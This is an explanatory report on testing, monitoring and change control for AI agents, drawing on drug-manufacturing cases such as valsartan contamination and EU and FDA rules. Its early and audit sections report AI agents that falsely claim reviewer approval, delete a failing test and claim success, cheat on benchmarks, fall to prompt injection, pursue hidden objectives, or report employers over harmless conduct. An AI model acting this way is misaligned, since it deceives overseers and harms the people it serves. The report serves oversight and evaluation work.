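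A failure rate counts a rude reply to a customer the same as a leaked medical record. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated about 79% of its 3,607 incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the proportions may not hold for agents in general. Even so, an owner who counted every incident equally would mostly be counting minor ones, and the total would barely change if the severe cases doubled.

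Severe failures are sometimes common enough to measure on their own. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. Agents evaded monitoring by, for example, falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved the work. In one case of misrepresenting success, an agent assigned to convert a set of software tests deleted one it could not convert, then announced that it had converted them all. At a rate of 2%, a sample of a few hundred sessions would usually contain several such cases.

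The owner can set a separate limit for each level of severity. For the refund agent, these might be 0.5% for paying an unqualified customer and 0.01% for revealing another customer's details. Having several limits does not weaken the evidence if the agent must pass the test for every one. An agent that breaks any limit still has at most a 5% chance of approval, because it would have to pass the test for that limit by luck. The drawback is that good agents have more chances to fail a test by bad luck.

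Some limits will be too strict to test. Ruling out a leak rate of 0.01% takes 30,000 clean runs, and a small company may not handle that many cases in a year. Such a company would do better to block the agent's access to other customers' records than to approve the agent after a few hundred clean runs.

### Runs that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but an agent that mishandles a task once will often mishandle it again. Dependence also arises between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents copy one another's cheats.

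Suppose the owner tests the refund agent on 60 tasks, ten times each, and finds 12 failures in 600 runs, a rate of 2%. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be 0.57 percentage points. But suppose all 12 failures came from two tasks, six from each. The owner has learned something about those two difficult tasks, and much less about how common such tasks are.

A clustered standard error allows for this. For each task, the owner subtracts the expected number of failures, here 0.2, from the actual number. The two bad tasks each have an excess of 5.8, and each of the other 58 has a shortfall of 0.2. Squaring these numbers, adding them up, taking the square root and dividing by 600 gives a standard error of 1.4 points, more than twice the original figure. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 2.9% to about 4.3%. (With so few failures both bounds are rough.)

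If there are no failures at all, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is plainly wrong. The owner then has to make an assumption about how similar the repeats are. With a correlation of *ρ* between runs of the same task and *m* runs per task, the effective number of runs is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If 600 clean runs consist of 60 tasks repeated ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, they are equivalent to about 109 independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.5% to about 2.7%. At worst, the repeats add no information, leaving the owner with 60 independent results and a bound of 5%. For estimating a failure rate across many kinds of work, new tasks are usually more informative than repeats of old ones.

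### Changes in the mix of tasks

An unchanged agent can still have a different failure rate next month if the mix of cases it handles changes. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 0.1% of simple claims and 2% of disputed ones. If one claim in ten is disputed, its overall failure rate is 0.29%, within its limit of 0.5%. If the disputed share rises to three in ten, the rate rises to 0.67%, above the limit.

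Experiments on cheating show similar effects. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants, and it suggests that training may suppress cheating only while an honest solution is within reach. Making the test environments harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. On the converted index, this is a rise from 0.50 to 0.80 without any change in the models.

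Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. Each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so even a model that never cheated under the strictest set could have a true cheating rate of up to 12%.

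When task types are known to differ, an owner can sample each one separately and give it its own limit. The owner then weights the separate rates by the current mix of work to get an overall rate. This way, testing many simple claims does not hide a problem with disputed ones. The method fails for types of task that nobody thought to separate, or that did not exist when the owner drew the sample.

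### Inputs chosen by an adversary

People search for words that will make an agent misbehave, whereas nobody at a tablet factory is looking for a powder that will jam the press. When people find such words, they can reuse and share them, so the agent's failure rate depends on who is trying and how often. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, attackers sent 5.7 million messages to AI models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. All 157,308 successful attempts came from 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or about a quarter.

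A small success rate per attempt also gives little protection from a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 25 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Skilled attackers learn from their failures, so this calculation understates the owner's risk.

A good record on ordinary work doesn't carry over to attacks either. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5% of runs in the tracker, as Faisal reports, well above the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, reports that two of them resisted prompt injection best, with attackers taking control in 2.3% and 2.5% of tests. (In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email.) Averaging the two kinds of failure into one index would hide the weakness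 that matters for a particular job.

The owner needs a separate limit for deliberate attacks, with a stated number of attempts and set of methods. Passing such a test shows that the agent resists those methods, but it does not put an upper bound on how often future attackers will succeed, even if the owner runs the same attacks thousands more times.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Researchers have recently found ways to learn more from each test by estimating how likely the model is to fail on a given query, even when it passes on the first try. Two queries may both get safe answers, though one would get a harmful answer once in 500 tries and the other once in a million. These probabilities give the owner a measure more like a tablet's strength, since they can get worse before any failure appears.

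*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses failure probabilities from a small evaluation to forecast the risk in a larger deployment. The more queries a model receives, the greater the chance that it is unusually likely to fail on one of them. The method fits an extreme-value distribution, a curve used for floods and other record events, to the highest probabilities and extends it to larger numbers of queries. The researchers tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the evaluation. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, but no one could check such a forecast in advance by direct testing.

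A related test appears in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Its researchers took 309 harmful requests, each paraphrased 25 ways, for a total of 7,725 queries. They estimated the risk for a random 30% of the queries and used it to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The calculation is simple once the estimates exist. If a share *s* of queries carries a risk above some threshold, the chance of meeting at least one of them in *n* independent queries is

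1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, for instance, the chance of at least one doing so is about 10% over 1,000 queries and 63% over 10,000. The predictions were reliable at different thresholds. But a random split would put paraphrases of most requests in both groups, which makes prediction easier than for new requests.

Both methods rely on future queries resembling the tested ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* covers changes in the number of queries but not in their kind, and suggests building the evaluation from past usage or a small trial release. That would suit the refund agent in a quiet month but not during a new fraud scheme. The experiments also concern answers to individual queries. To apply the same approach to an agent, the owner would have to replay each case many times in a safe copy of its tools, and replaying 50 steps takes far more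 compute than generating one chatbot answer. The forecasts are probably most useful for deciding where to test next, and for refusing renewal when they show a high risk that ordinary runs have missed. They are weaker grounds for approving an agent that has too few clean runs.

### Is the index worth keeping?

For tablets, Cpk is an adequate measure of the margin inside the limits, provided the company also reports its confidence interval and checks the control chart. Cpk combines the mean and the spread of a real measurement, and it can fall from 2.0 to 1.33 before any batch fails. Crossley, a quality engineer, thinks it has "serious flaws" as a measure of quality but concedes that it "requires little effort to comprehend".

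Ppk lacks even that advantage for agents whose runs either pass or fail. "The agent fails in 4.1% of runs" is easier to understand than "the agent has an index of 0.58", and the index adds no information. The index also makes important differences look smaller. A 4.1% failure rate is five times a 0.8% rate, but the corresponding indices are 0.58 and 0.80. The index's target of 1.33 has nothing to do with what the agent's users can tolerate. Ppk could be useful for attributes that are measured on a scale, such as response time, if the owner allows for their skewed distributions.

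For everything else, the owner should compare the upper confidence bound on each failure rate with its limit instead of using the index. If the refund agent makes two wrong payments in 1,500 independent cases, the 95% upper bound is 0.42%, below the limit of 0.5%, and the owner has grounds to renew. If it makes two wrong payments in 1,000 cases, the observed rate is only 0.2%, but the bound is 0.63%, which is above the limit. The agent may well be good enough, but the owner has not yet shown that it is, and should grade more cases or narrow the approval.

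## Valsartan: a contaminant that routine tests did not measure

For about six years, the valsartan that the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical sold for use in blood-pressure tablets contained a probable carcinogen, N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA). Huahai's routine tests did not measure NDMA, and regulators had not expected it. Valsartan belongs to a family of drugs called sartans, and according to EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines*, nobody had recognized nitrosamines, the chemical group that includes NDMA, as possible impurities in these drugs.

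### The change and its chemistry

In November 2011 Huahai approved a new way of making valsartan to increase the yield and lower costs. The change included a different solvent, according to the FDA's warning letter to the company, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018).

The valsartan molecule contains a tetrazole, a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom. Manufacturers build the ring with an azide, a reactive compound that can itself damage DNA, so they have to destroy any left over. Huahai did this with sodium nitrite and acid. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) traces the NDMA to this step. The solvent, dimethylformamide, can break down into dimethylamine, which reacts with nitrite in acid to form NDMA. *Sartan Case Study* (Teasdale, 2019) adds that the mixture spent 13 hours at 80°C with zinc chloride, which may have helped the solvent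 break down.

The nitrite was added to remove a dangerous substance but helped create another, NDMA, so staff could have followed the new recipe perfectly and still produced the contaminant. The timing of the ring-forming step also mattered. Ruepp, Frötschl and colleagues (2021) note in *The EU Response to the Presence of Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicines* that forming the ring in the final step led to high levels of nitrosamines in several sartans. Makers of candesartan, another sartan, often form the ring earlier, and later purification can remove the contaminant.

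### Should Huahai have foreseen it?

Huahai assessed the new process under its change control procedure. The FDA objected because Huahai had not considered what toxic substances the solvent's breakdown products might form, or whether the new process needed new tests.

The company replied that predicting NDMA would have required "an extra dimension over current industry practice". The FDA answered that common practice does not always meet the legal requirements. But Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* points out that the agency's leaders had earlier suggested the company could not have been expected to know.

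EFPIA, a European drug industry federation, also blamed the manufacturer. In EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020), the federation acknowledged that companies developed the sartans before the international guideline on DNA-damaging impurities existed. But it argued that the guideline's principles, properly applied, would have prevented the contamination.

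Teasdale describes that kind of assessment for another sartan. It identified every point where nitrite or a suitable amine could be present, then calculated how much of each the later steps would remove. The two could never be present together, so NDMA could not form, and tests on more than 40 batches found none. Huahai's task was harder, because by 2019 manufacturers knew which contaminant to look for. Still, chemists had already studied the reaction between nitrite and amines extensively, and someone who listed the ingredients of Huahai's new process and asked what they could form together might have found NDMA in 2011.

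### Why valsartan passed its tests

A purity test typically sets limits for particular impurities and a general limit for any others. One valsartan manufacturer told the EMA that it controlled a different nitrosamine under a general limit of 0.10%, or 1,000 parts per million (ppm), according to EMA's *Assessment report* (2019). Huahai's valsartan contained an average of 60 ppm of NDMA, and its worst batch contained 240 ppm, so every batch would have passed under a limit like that. A control chart of overall purity would have helped little, because NDMA lowered the purity of even the worst batch by only 0.024 percentage points.

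The test for leftover solvents did show a sign of the problem. It uses an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and records each as a peak on a graph. Huahai's graphs had an unidentified peak about where NDMA would appear. The company told FDA inspectors that it had considered the peak to be noise and had not investigated it. At least one such peak appears in the graphs for the batches Huahai made in 2012 to validate the new process.

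So Huahai had a sign of the contaminant from the start, but no rule that someone had to explain an unfamiliar peak. In another case, two batches of partly finished valsartan failed a test for an unknown impurity. Huahai planned to identify the impurity but never did. It reprocessed the batches and released them for further production.

Outside inspections did not prevent the problem either. *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (Brennan, 2018) reported that the FDA sent Huahai lists of quality defects in November 2016 and May 2017.

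### Discovery and recalls

On June 6, 2018, Huahai received a complaint from a customer whose own solvent test had shown an unknown peak. This time the peak was identified as NDMA. Huahai concluded that only one of its valsartan processes was affected, but the FDA then found NDMA in batches from another process, which did not use the suspect solvent. Huahai's investigation had not properly considered other sources, such as recycled solvents and shared production lines. More than two months after reporting NDMA, the company reported a second carcinogenic nitrosamine, NDEA, in batches from 2011 to 2015.

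The EU and the US recalled affected valsartan, and China, Taiwan and South Korea followed, according to Pharmacy Magazine's *EMA*. The recalls later extended to losartan and irbesartan and involved products from at least ten companies, according to GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021). One of them, Mylan, recalled every lot of its valsartan products distributed in the US between March 2017 and November 2018 because of traces of NDEA. By the end of January 2019, European authorities had suspended 11 certificates for sartan ingredients, seven of them for valsartan.

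Regulators then found nitrosamines in unrelated drugs. The EU suspended all ranitidine, a heartburn medicine that can form NDMA as it degrades, and later tests found low levels of nitrosamines in the diabetes drug metformin. Ruepp and colleagues warned that other causes might still be discovered.

### How much NDMA was there, and how dangerous was it?

The EMA calculated an acceptable intake from experiments in which a daily dose of 0.096 mg per kilogram gave half the rats tumors. It assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, so one 50,000th of that dose would cause one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. For a person weighing 50 kg, the acceptable intake is 96 nanograms a day.

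| Valsartan, at 320 mg a day | NDMA, ppm | NDMA per day, micrograms | Multiple of acceptable intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable intake | 0.3 | 0.096 | 1 |
| Average of 6,833 Huahai batches | 60.1 | 19.2 | 200 |
| Highest average in finished tablets | 75.4 | 24.1 | 251 |
| Worst Huahai batch | 240.1 | 76.8 | 800 |

The acceptable intake applies to 70 years of daily use, a total of about 2.45 mg. A patient who took the highest dose for six years, in tablets containing 24.1 micrograms each, would have swallowed about 52.8 mg, or 21.5 times as much. The estimated risk is therefore 21.5 extra cancers per 100,000 patients, or about 1 in 5,000. Including NDEA exposure raises the estimate to 29.5 per 100,000, or about 1 in 3,400.

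These figures are deliberately cautious estimates, extrapolated from rats to people and to doses much lower than any experiment could test. Another accepted method put the NDMA risk at 9.6 to 14 per 100,000. The EMA called the added risk very low compared with a lifetime cancer risk of about 50%, and warned patients that stopping their medicine without advice would be much more dangerous.

An early Danish study of 5,150 patients found no clear increase in cancer. Those exposed to NDMA had an estimated 1.09 times the usual rate (95% interval 0.85 to 1.41), but the average follow-up of 4.6 years was too short to settle the question. Ordinary reports of side effects would also have been unlikely to reveal the contamination, because about 20 extra cancers would be hard to detect among the roughly 50,000 expected in 100,000 people.

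### What European regulators blamed, and the revision of Annex 15

The EU's medicines regulators began a "lessons learnt" exercise in 2019 and published their report in June 2020. They blamed manufacturers' limited knowledge of their own processes, inadequate investigation of quality problems and weak control of contamination. Inspectors had also found poor change management at some factories. *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities* (Spinei, 2019) describes "superficial" investigations that looked only at the main chemical route and ignored recycled solvents, raw materials and water.

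One of the regulators' recommendations was to make Annex 15, the EU's guidance on validation, mandatory for companies that make only active ingredients, as Huahai did for its European customers. Annex 15 is currently optional for such companies. EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026), issued for comment in February, proposes this change. The revision would also put more emphasis on process development, change control and periodic review, and extend validation to the recovery of solvents.

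The paper originally scheduled a draft for April 2026 and the final text for December. A corrected version moved the draft to December 2026 and the final text to April 2028, nearly ten years after the customer's complaint. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, a trade overview, describes the concept paper but no draft.

Some of these proposals would have helped more at Huahai than others. Ingredient makers would have to investigate results that fail predefined criteria, but the peak in the solvent test did not fail any. A company that understands its process better is more likely to catch such a problem, because that knowledge could lead it to add the missing test. Citeline's *The EU's Top Valsartan Lesson* reports that the regulators also want ingredient makers to document how they developed their processes and show inspectors the records.

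### Looking for failures that nobody has listed

Charting results over time can reveal only the kinds of failure that someone chose to measure, and a change can create a new kind. Suppose the owner of the refund agent lets it send emails so that it can settle disputed claims faster. Its rates of wrong payments and leaked details stay well within their limits, but it also starts promising customers credit on future orders, which it had no means of doing before. The owner doesn't track promises, so all the charts look normal.

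The owner could start by reasoning about the change, as Teasdale did with the other sartan. Access to email and access to customer records may each be harmless alone, but together they let the agent send one customer's details to another. Listing such combinations before approving a change takes little effort. Such reasoning works less well for agents than for chemicals because nobody has an equivalent of reaction chemistry that predicts what an agent will do with a new tool.

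A second check would compare everything the agent does with what it did when it was approved. The FDA asked Huahai for a similar procedure for regularly comparing all the impurities in a product with the product's historical profile. An agent's profile might include which tools it uses, in what order, and whom it contacts. If the refund agent began writing to customers after their cases had closed, someone would have to explain why, even if the agent had broken no rule. As with signals on a control chart, many of these differences would be harmless.

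People can also read a random sample of runs without a checklist and note anything they did not expect. If the agent makes unauthorized promises in 1% of its runs, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But the reader has to recognize the problem. If readers notice only half of such promises, the chance of catching one falls to 78%, and they would need to read about 600 runs to bring it back to 95%. Huahai's staff saw the unexplained peak but took it for noise, and OpenAI released a 2025 update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers felt that the update was slightly off.

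### Unscripted audits

Some failures appear too rarely in ordinary work for readers to find, so auditors try to provoke them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a problem without being told what it was. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scoring system used in training would rate highly, even if users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model. Three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data, examining the model's internal activity and questioning it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

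Like the fourth team, many companies that deploy agents cannot see the model's training data or internal workings, because they rent the model. They may have to rely on the developer for the deeper kind of audit. The experiment had only one model and four teams, and the teams knew they were looking for something suspicious.

*Petri* (2025), an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates part of the work. A person describes a situation to explore, and an AI auditor plays the users and simulates the tools over many turns, adapting as the conversation develops. Another model scores the transcripts and picks out the most worrying for people to read. In a trial with 14 models and 111 starting instructions, some models tried to report a simulated employer for supposed wrongdoing even when the conduct was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. A company that measured only whether its agent finished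 its tasks could easily miss that behavior.

Petri is less open-ended than a chemist's screen for unknown substances. People choose the starting situations, and the scoring model looks for listed kinds of behavior, so a failure that neither covers could still go undetected. An owner could reduce this risk by changing the situations at every review and having people read some transcripts that scored well. User complaints can also reveal unexpected failures, just as a customer exposed the NDMA.

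These methods are meant to find new things to measure, and none of them produces a failure rate to compare with a limit. After 2018, NDMA became a quality attribute with its own test and limit. An owner who discovers that an agent makes unauthorized promises can likewise set a limit for them and check for them at the next renewal. Manufacturers could also test batches made years earlier for NDMA. An agent's owner can check old runs for promises only if full records of them were kept, because a stored pass or fail mark would not show whether the agent had been making promises all along.

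## How medical regulators treat AI models that change

Huahai changed its valsartan process without working out which new tests the change required. Medical regulators now face the same problem with AI models and have taken two approaches. In the EU, a draft annex on AI in drug manufacturing would limit the most important uses to models that stay fixed, and would require a decision about retesting for any change. In the US, the FDA lets makers of AI medical devices agree with it in advance on certain changes and the tests each change must pass.

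### The EU's draft Annex 22

The six-page draft *Annex 22* covers AI models in "critical" applications of good manufacturing practice (GMP), meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. EMA inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, and the European Commission consulted on it from July to October 2025.

A hypothetical model examines photographs of filled vials and rejects the defective ones. Before anyone tests it, an expert in the process has to approve a description of its input space (the full range of data it will receive, including rare variations). For the vials, this might cover the type of glass, the fill level, the lighting and every known kind of defect. The company divides the input space into subgroups where that makes sense, for example by factory or by type of defect.

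The expert also approves the acceptance criteria before testing starts. The criteria can differ between subgroups, but they must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) that most companies have never measured how often their staff make mistakes, so they would have to do that before setting the criteria. Measuring the error rate can take a lot of data. If a company graded 1,000 staff decisions and found eight errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.35% to 1.57%.

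Each subgroup needs enough test data to support a conclusion. If a test set of 2,000 photographs includes only 20 hairline cracks, a model that catches all 20 could still miss up to 14% of such cracks, at 95% confidence.

The test data also have to be independent, meaning that nobody used them to build the model. If the company sets them aside from a larger pool, the developers must never have had access to them. The company logs who opens the data and how many times it has tested on them. That count matters because a company could keep testing new versions until one passed. If each bad version has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is 64%.

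Once the model is in use, the company must evaluate every change to the model, the surrounding system, the process, or the objects the model examines, such as a new vial design. It must justify any decision not to retest the model. It must also have configuration control, including measures to detect unauthorized changes.

Finally, the company monitors both the model's performance and its inputs. If a lamp dims, the vial model might miss more cracks, but the company would detect this only after someone had checked enough of the model's decisions. It could detect the darker photographs sooner, because it can measure brightness without knowing which vials are cracked.

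### The exclusion of large language models

The draft covers only static models, which do not learn during use, and deterministic ones, which always give the same output for the same input. It states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them for other work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

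The draft drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026), and industry associations asked the agency to allow language models in critical applications under a robust, risk-based framework. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell (2026) that the drafters would consider replacing the test of whether a model is deterministic. They might instead assess the model's effect on patients and products, and how the manufacturer could reduce the risks.

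The EMA held a workshop on this on June 30 and July 1, 2026. According to its event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, it asked experts whether guardrails can reliably catch fabricated data, how guardrails stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. The EMA had invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to speakers from industry associations. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

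Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on November 4, 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The EMA had hoped to publish the final version by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting put publication in early 2027. For now, the exclusion remains the regulators' published position.

### Is variable output the real obstacle?

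Drug makers routinely validate variable processes, so variation alone is a weak reason to exclude a model. In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, Klimas compares AI models with the people who inspect sterile drugs for visible defects. Inspectors miss some defects, and the same inspector may reject a vial one time and accept it the next. Drug makers measure this with Knapp tests, in which inspectors examine the same containers repeatedly to show how often they reject each one. An automated system then has to perform at least as well as the inspectors. Klimas would qualify AI models in a similar way, then requalify them periodically and investigate if their performance drifted.

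The comparison with people is limited because, as Klimas concedes, unexpected behavior in an AI model can be more abrupt and more systemic than in a person. A fault in a model can affect every site that uses it on the same day, whereas a tired inspector affects one shift.

Making a language model deterministic would not solve this. The model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates, but its operator can set it to always pick the most likely one. If the serving software also does its arithmetic the same way each time, the same input will produce the same output, but the model may be no more accurate. One model might have a 1% chance of getting any claim wrong, while another always gets the same 1% of claims wrong. They fail equally often on new claims, and ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without an error for either model.

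Repeatable output is most useful when the inputs also repeat. If a model checks digital files of 40 label designs, the company can test all 40 and know every answer the model will give. But customers' messages and incident reports are rarely identical, and a model that answers one correctly may get a slightly reworded version wrong. So the value of repeatable output depends on how well the company can describe the inputs.

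A case in Pharmaceutical Online shows how a poorly described input space can cause errors. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, advised a European drug maker that used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing deviations from written reports. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A periodic review then found that every deviation from one site had been rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. When reports lacked familiar terms from the training data, such as "sterile", the model gave lower ratings, even to some deviations that should have been rated high risk.

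A deterministic model could have made the same mistake. The draft's requirement to describe the inputs and test each subgroup would have helped, since the draft lists the factory's location as an example of how to divide the inputs. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. This is one consultant's account of one client, but it shows an error that became visible only when someone compared a few months of results.

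It also shows the limits of human review. The draft lets a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then monitor that person's performance, as it would for any other manual task. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers can spot particular errors, such as a fabricated reference, under realistic time pressure. If a company planted 20 errors in a reviewer's normal work and the reviewer caught 17, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The test would also have missed the problem at the packaging site unless someone had thought to plant a packaging deviation with too low a rating.

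Drapeau describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

For open-ended work, describing the inputs is much harder than controlling variation. ISPE (2025) objected that testing the "full sample space", as the draft requires, is often not feasible even for the models the draft allows. It is harder still for agents, because their inputs include everything their tools return. If an agent takes ten steps and each could return any of five kinds of result, there are about 9.8 million possible sequences. The agent's choices also affect which sequences occur, so changing its instructions can change the inputs it receives.

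Drapeau identifies other obstacles, including explanations that may not reflect how the model reached its answer and confidence scores that do not measure whether the answer is true. A company that rents a language model also cannot prove that its test cases were absent from the training data. The draft partly solves this problem by allowing companies to collect test data after training ends. The owner of the refund agent could use last month's claims. Unannounced changes by the provider are harder to deal with.

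These objections suggest that the draft's exclusion is too broad. It bars language models from critical work whether they compare label text with an approved version or investigate why a batch failed, although the first task is much narrower. Industry opinion is divided. An article published by ISPE calls language models unsuitable for active decisions in critical GMP processes, but in its formal comments ISPE asked regulators to allow them where the company can justify the risk.

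An agent's owner can still describe part of the input space. The refund agent's owner could list the kinds of claim it has tested, such as late deliveries and damaged goods, and send anything else to staff. The share of claims that fit no category then measures input drift. If that share was 2% at approval, about 10 claims in a later batch of 500 should fall outside the list. Thirty would be more than six standard deviations above that, and the owner should find out what customers are now asking for. The check depends on software or a person sorting claims correctly, and it will not catch a new fraud disguised as an ordinary late delivery.

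### Changes approved in advance

Device makers in the US normally have to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for a company that wants to retrain an AI model every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the company describe such changes in its original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

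The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and reissued it in August 2025 as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plans are optional. They have three parts, which agency staff explained in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025):

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, and whether the company will make it manually or automatically and on all devices or only some.
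- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance criteria for every change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Suitable changes include retraining a model on new data to make it more accurate, accepting the same kind of signal from a new source, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. FDA staff recommend that a company keep to a few specific changes it can verify. They will consider automatic updates but suggest setting clear limits on them.

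A change falls outside the plan if the plan does not describe it or if it alters what the device is for. Changes to the conditions or patients the device is approved for usually fall outside too, though a company may be able to include compatibility with an additional device in the plan. The plan is also specific to one authorized version of the device. If the company makes a significant change that the plan does not cover, it must resubmit the plan with the modified device.

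The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient. The system's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of real lesions the system finds) and specificity (the share of healthy areas it leaves alone) stay above set levels. The company retrains the model, which becomes 20% faster and performs equivalently in the required tests, so the company can release the update and record the change in its own quality system. The company then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan does not mention doses, so the company has to apply to the FDA.

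Suppose instead that the plan sets a minimum sensitivity of 90%, and the retrained model finds 364 of 400 lesions, or 91%. The model passes if only the measured figure has to reach 90%, but it fails if the company must show with 95% confidence that the true figure is at least 90%, because the lower confidence bound is 88.6%. At a measured sensitivity of 91%, passing the stricter test would take about 2,200 lesions. The plan therefore has to specify which test applies before anyone sees the results.

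If a change fails, the company cannot release it under the plan. It can try to improve the model or assess the change under the ordinary rules, which usually means a new application. The version already on sale keeps its authorization. The main difference between a change plan and reauthorization is that the plan governs whether a new version may replace the old one, but not whether the old one should stay authorized.

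The FDA also guards against small losses that accumulate. The impact assessment compares each modified version with the original device. If a company compared each update only with the previous one and accepted a loss of up to one percentage point each time, sensitivity could fall from 95% to 90% in five updates, even though every update passed. Drug makers run a similar risk when they keep recalculating their control limits from recent batches.

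Most of the applications with plans that the FDA had reviewed by January 2025 were for devices that use machine learning. Some commenters on the draft guidance asked how companies should monitor devices after sale as part of a plan. Monitoring matters because even an unchanged device can perform worse if, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see different patients. The FDA recommends that, as a company makes changes to a device, the labeling describe each change and summarize the device's current performance.

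### A change plan for an agent

The owner of the refund agent could write a similar plan and take its limits from the approved envelope. For wrong payments, the owner could reuse the earlier test, which allows two errors in about 1,260 cases.

| Proposed change | Approve in advance? | Test or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions but keep the same rules | Yes | No more than two wrong payments in 1,260 new cases |
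| Replace the order-lookup tool with one that returns the same information | Yes | Compare both tools on past orders, then run the same test |
| Accept claims in a second language | Yes | Separate sample and limit for that language |
| Move to a newer version of the same model | Yes, with extra tests | Every failure limit, deliberate attacks and a small trial |
| Switch to another company's model | No | Past evidence about rare failures no longer applies |
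| Raise the refund limit from $100 to $500 | No | Each wrong payment could cost five times as much |
| Let the agent send emails | No | It could fail in ways that have no test or limit |

A newer version of the same model is the hardest case. Providers update their models often, so excluding new versions would make the plan much less useful. But a new version may fail in ways nobody has listed. The owner could have people read a random sample of its runs without a checklist, then give it 5% of real claims while the old version handles the rest. If the new version began using its tools in an unfamiliar way, the owner would treat the update as a change outside the plan, even if the new version had made no wrong payments.

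No pre-approved change should loosen the software that enforces permissions. This matters most for limits too strict to retest after every update, such as the limit on leaked customer details.

Changes can also interact. Five optional changes can be combined in 31 ways, and testing every combination on 1,260 cases would take about 39,000 test runs. It is more practical to make one change at a time and test the version that will run, always against the limits and the originally approved agent. If two updates to the instructions pass separately, the owner still has to test them together before using both.

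An agent's memory needs its own rule. An agent with a fixed model and a growing memory would meet the definition of "static" in the draft Annex 22's glossary, which requires only that the model's parameters be frozen. But it could fall outside the annex's scope, which excludes models that adapt their performance during use by taking in new data. Following the FDA's approach to automatic updates, the plan could allow the agent to remember facts about an open claim and require it to delete them when the claim closes. If the agent carried lessons from one customer to the next, its behavior could change without any update for the owner to test.

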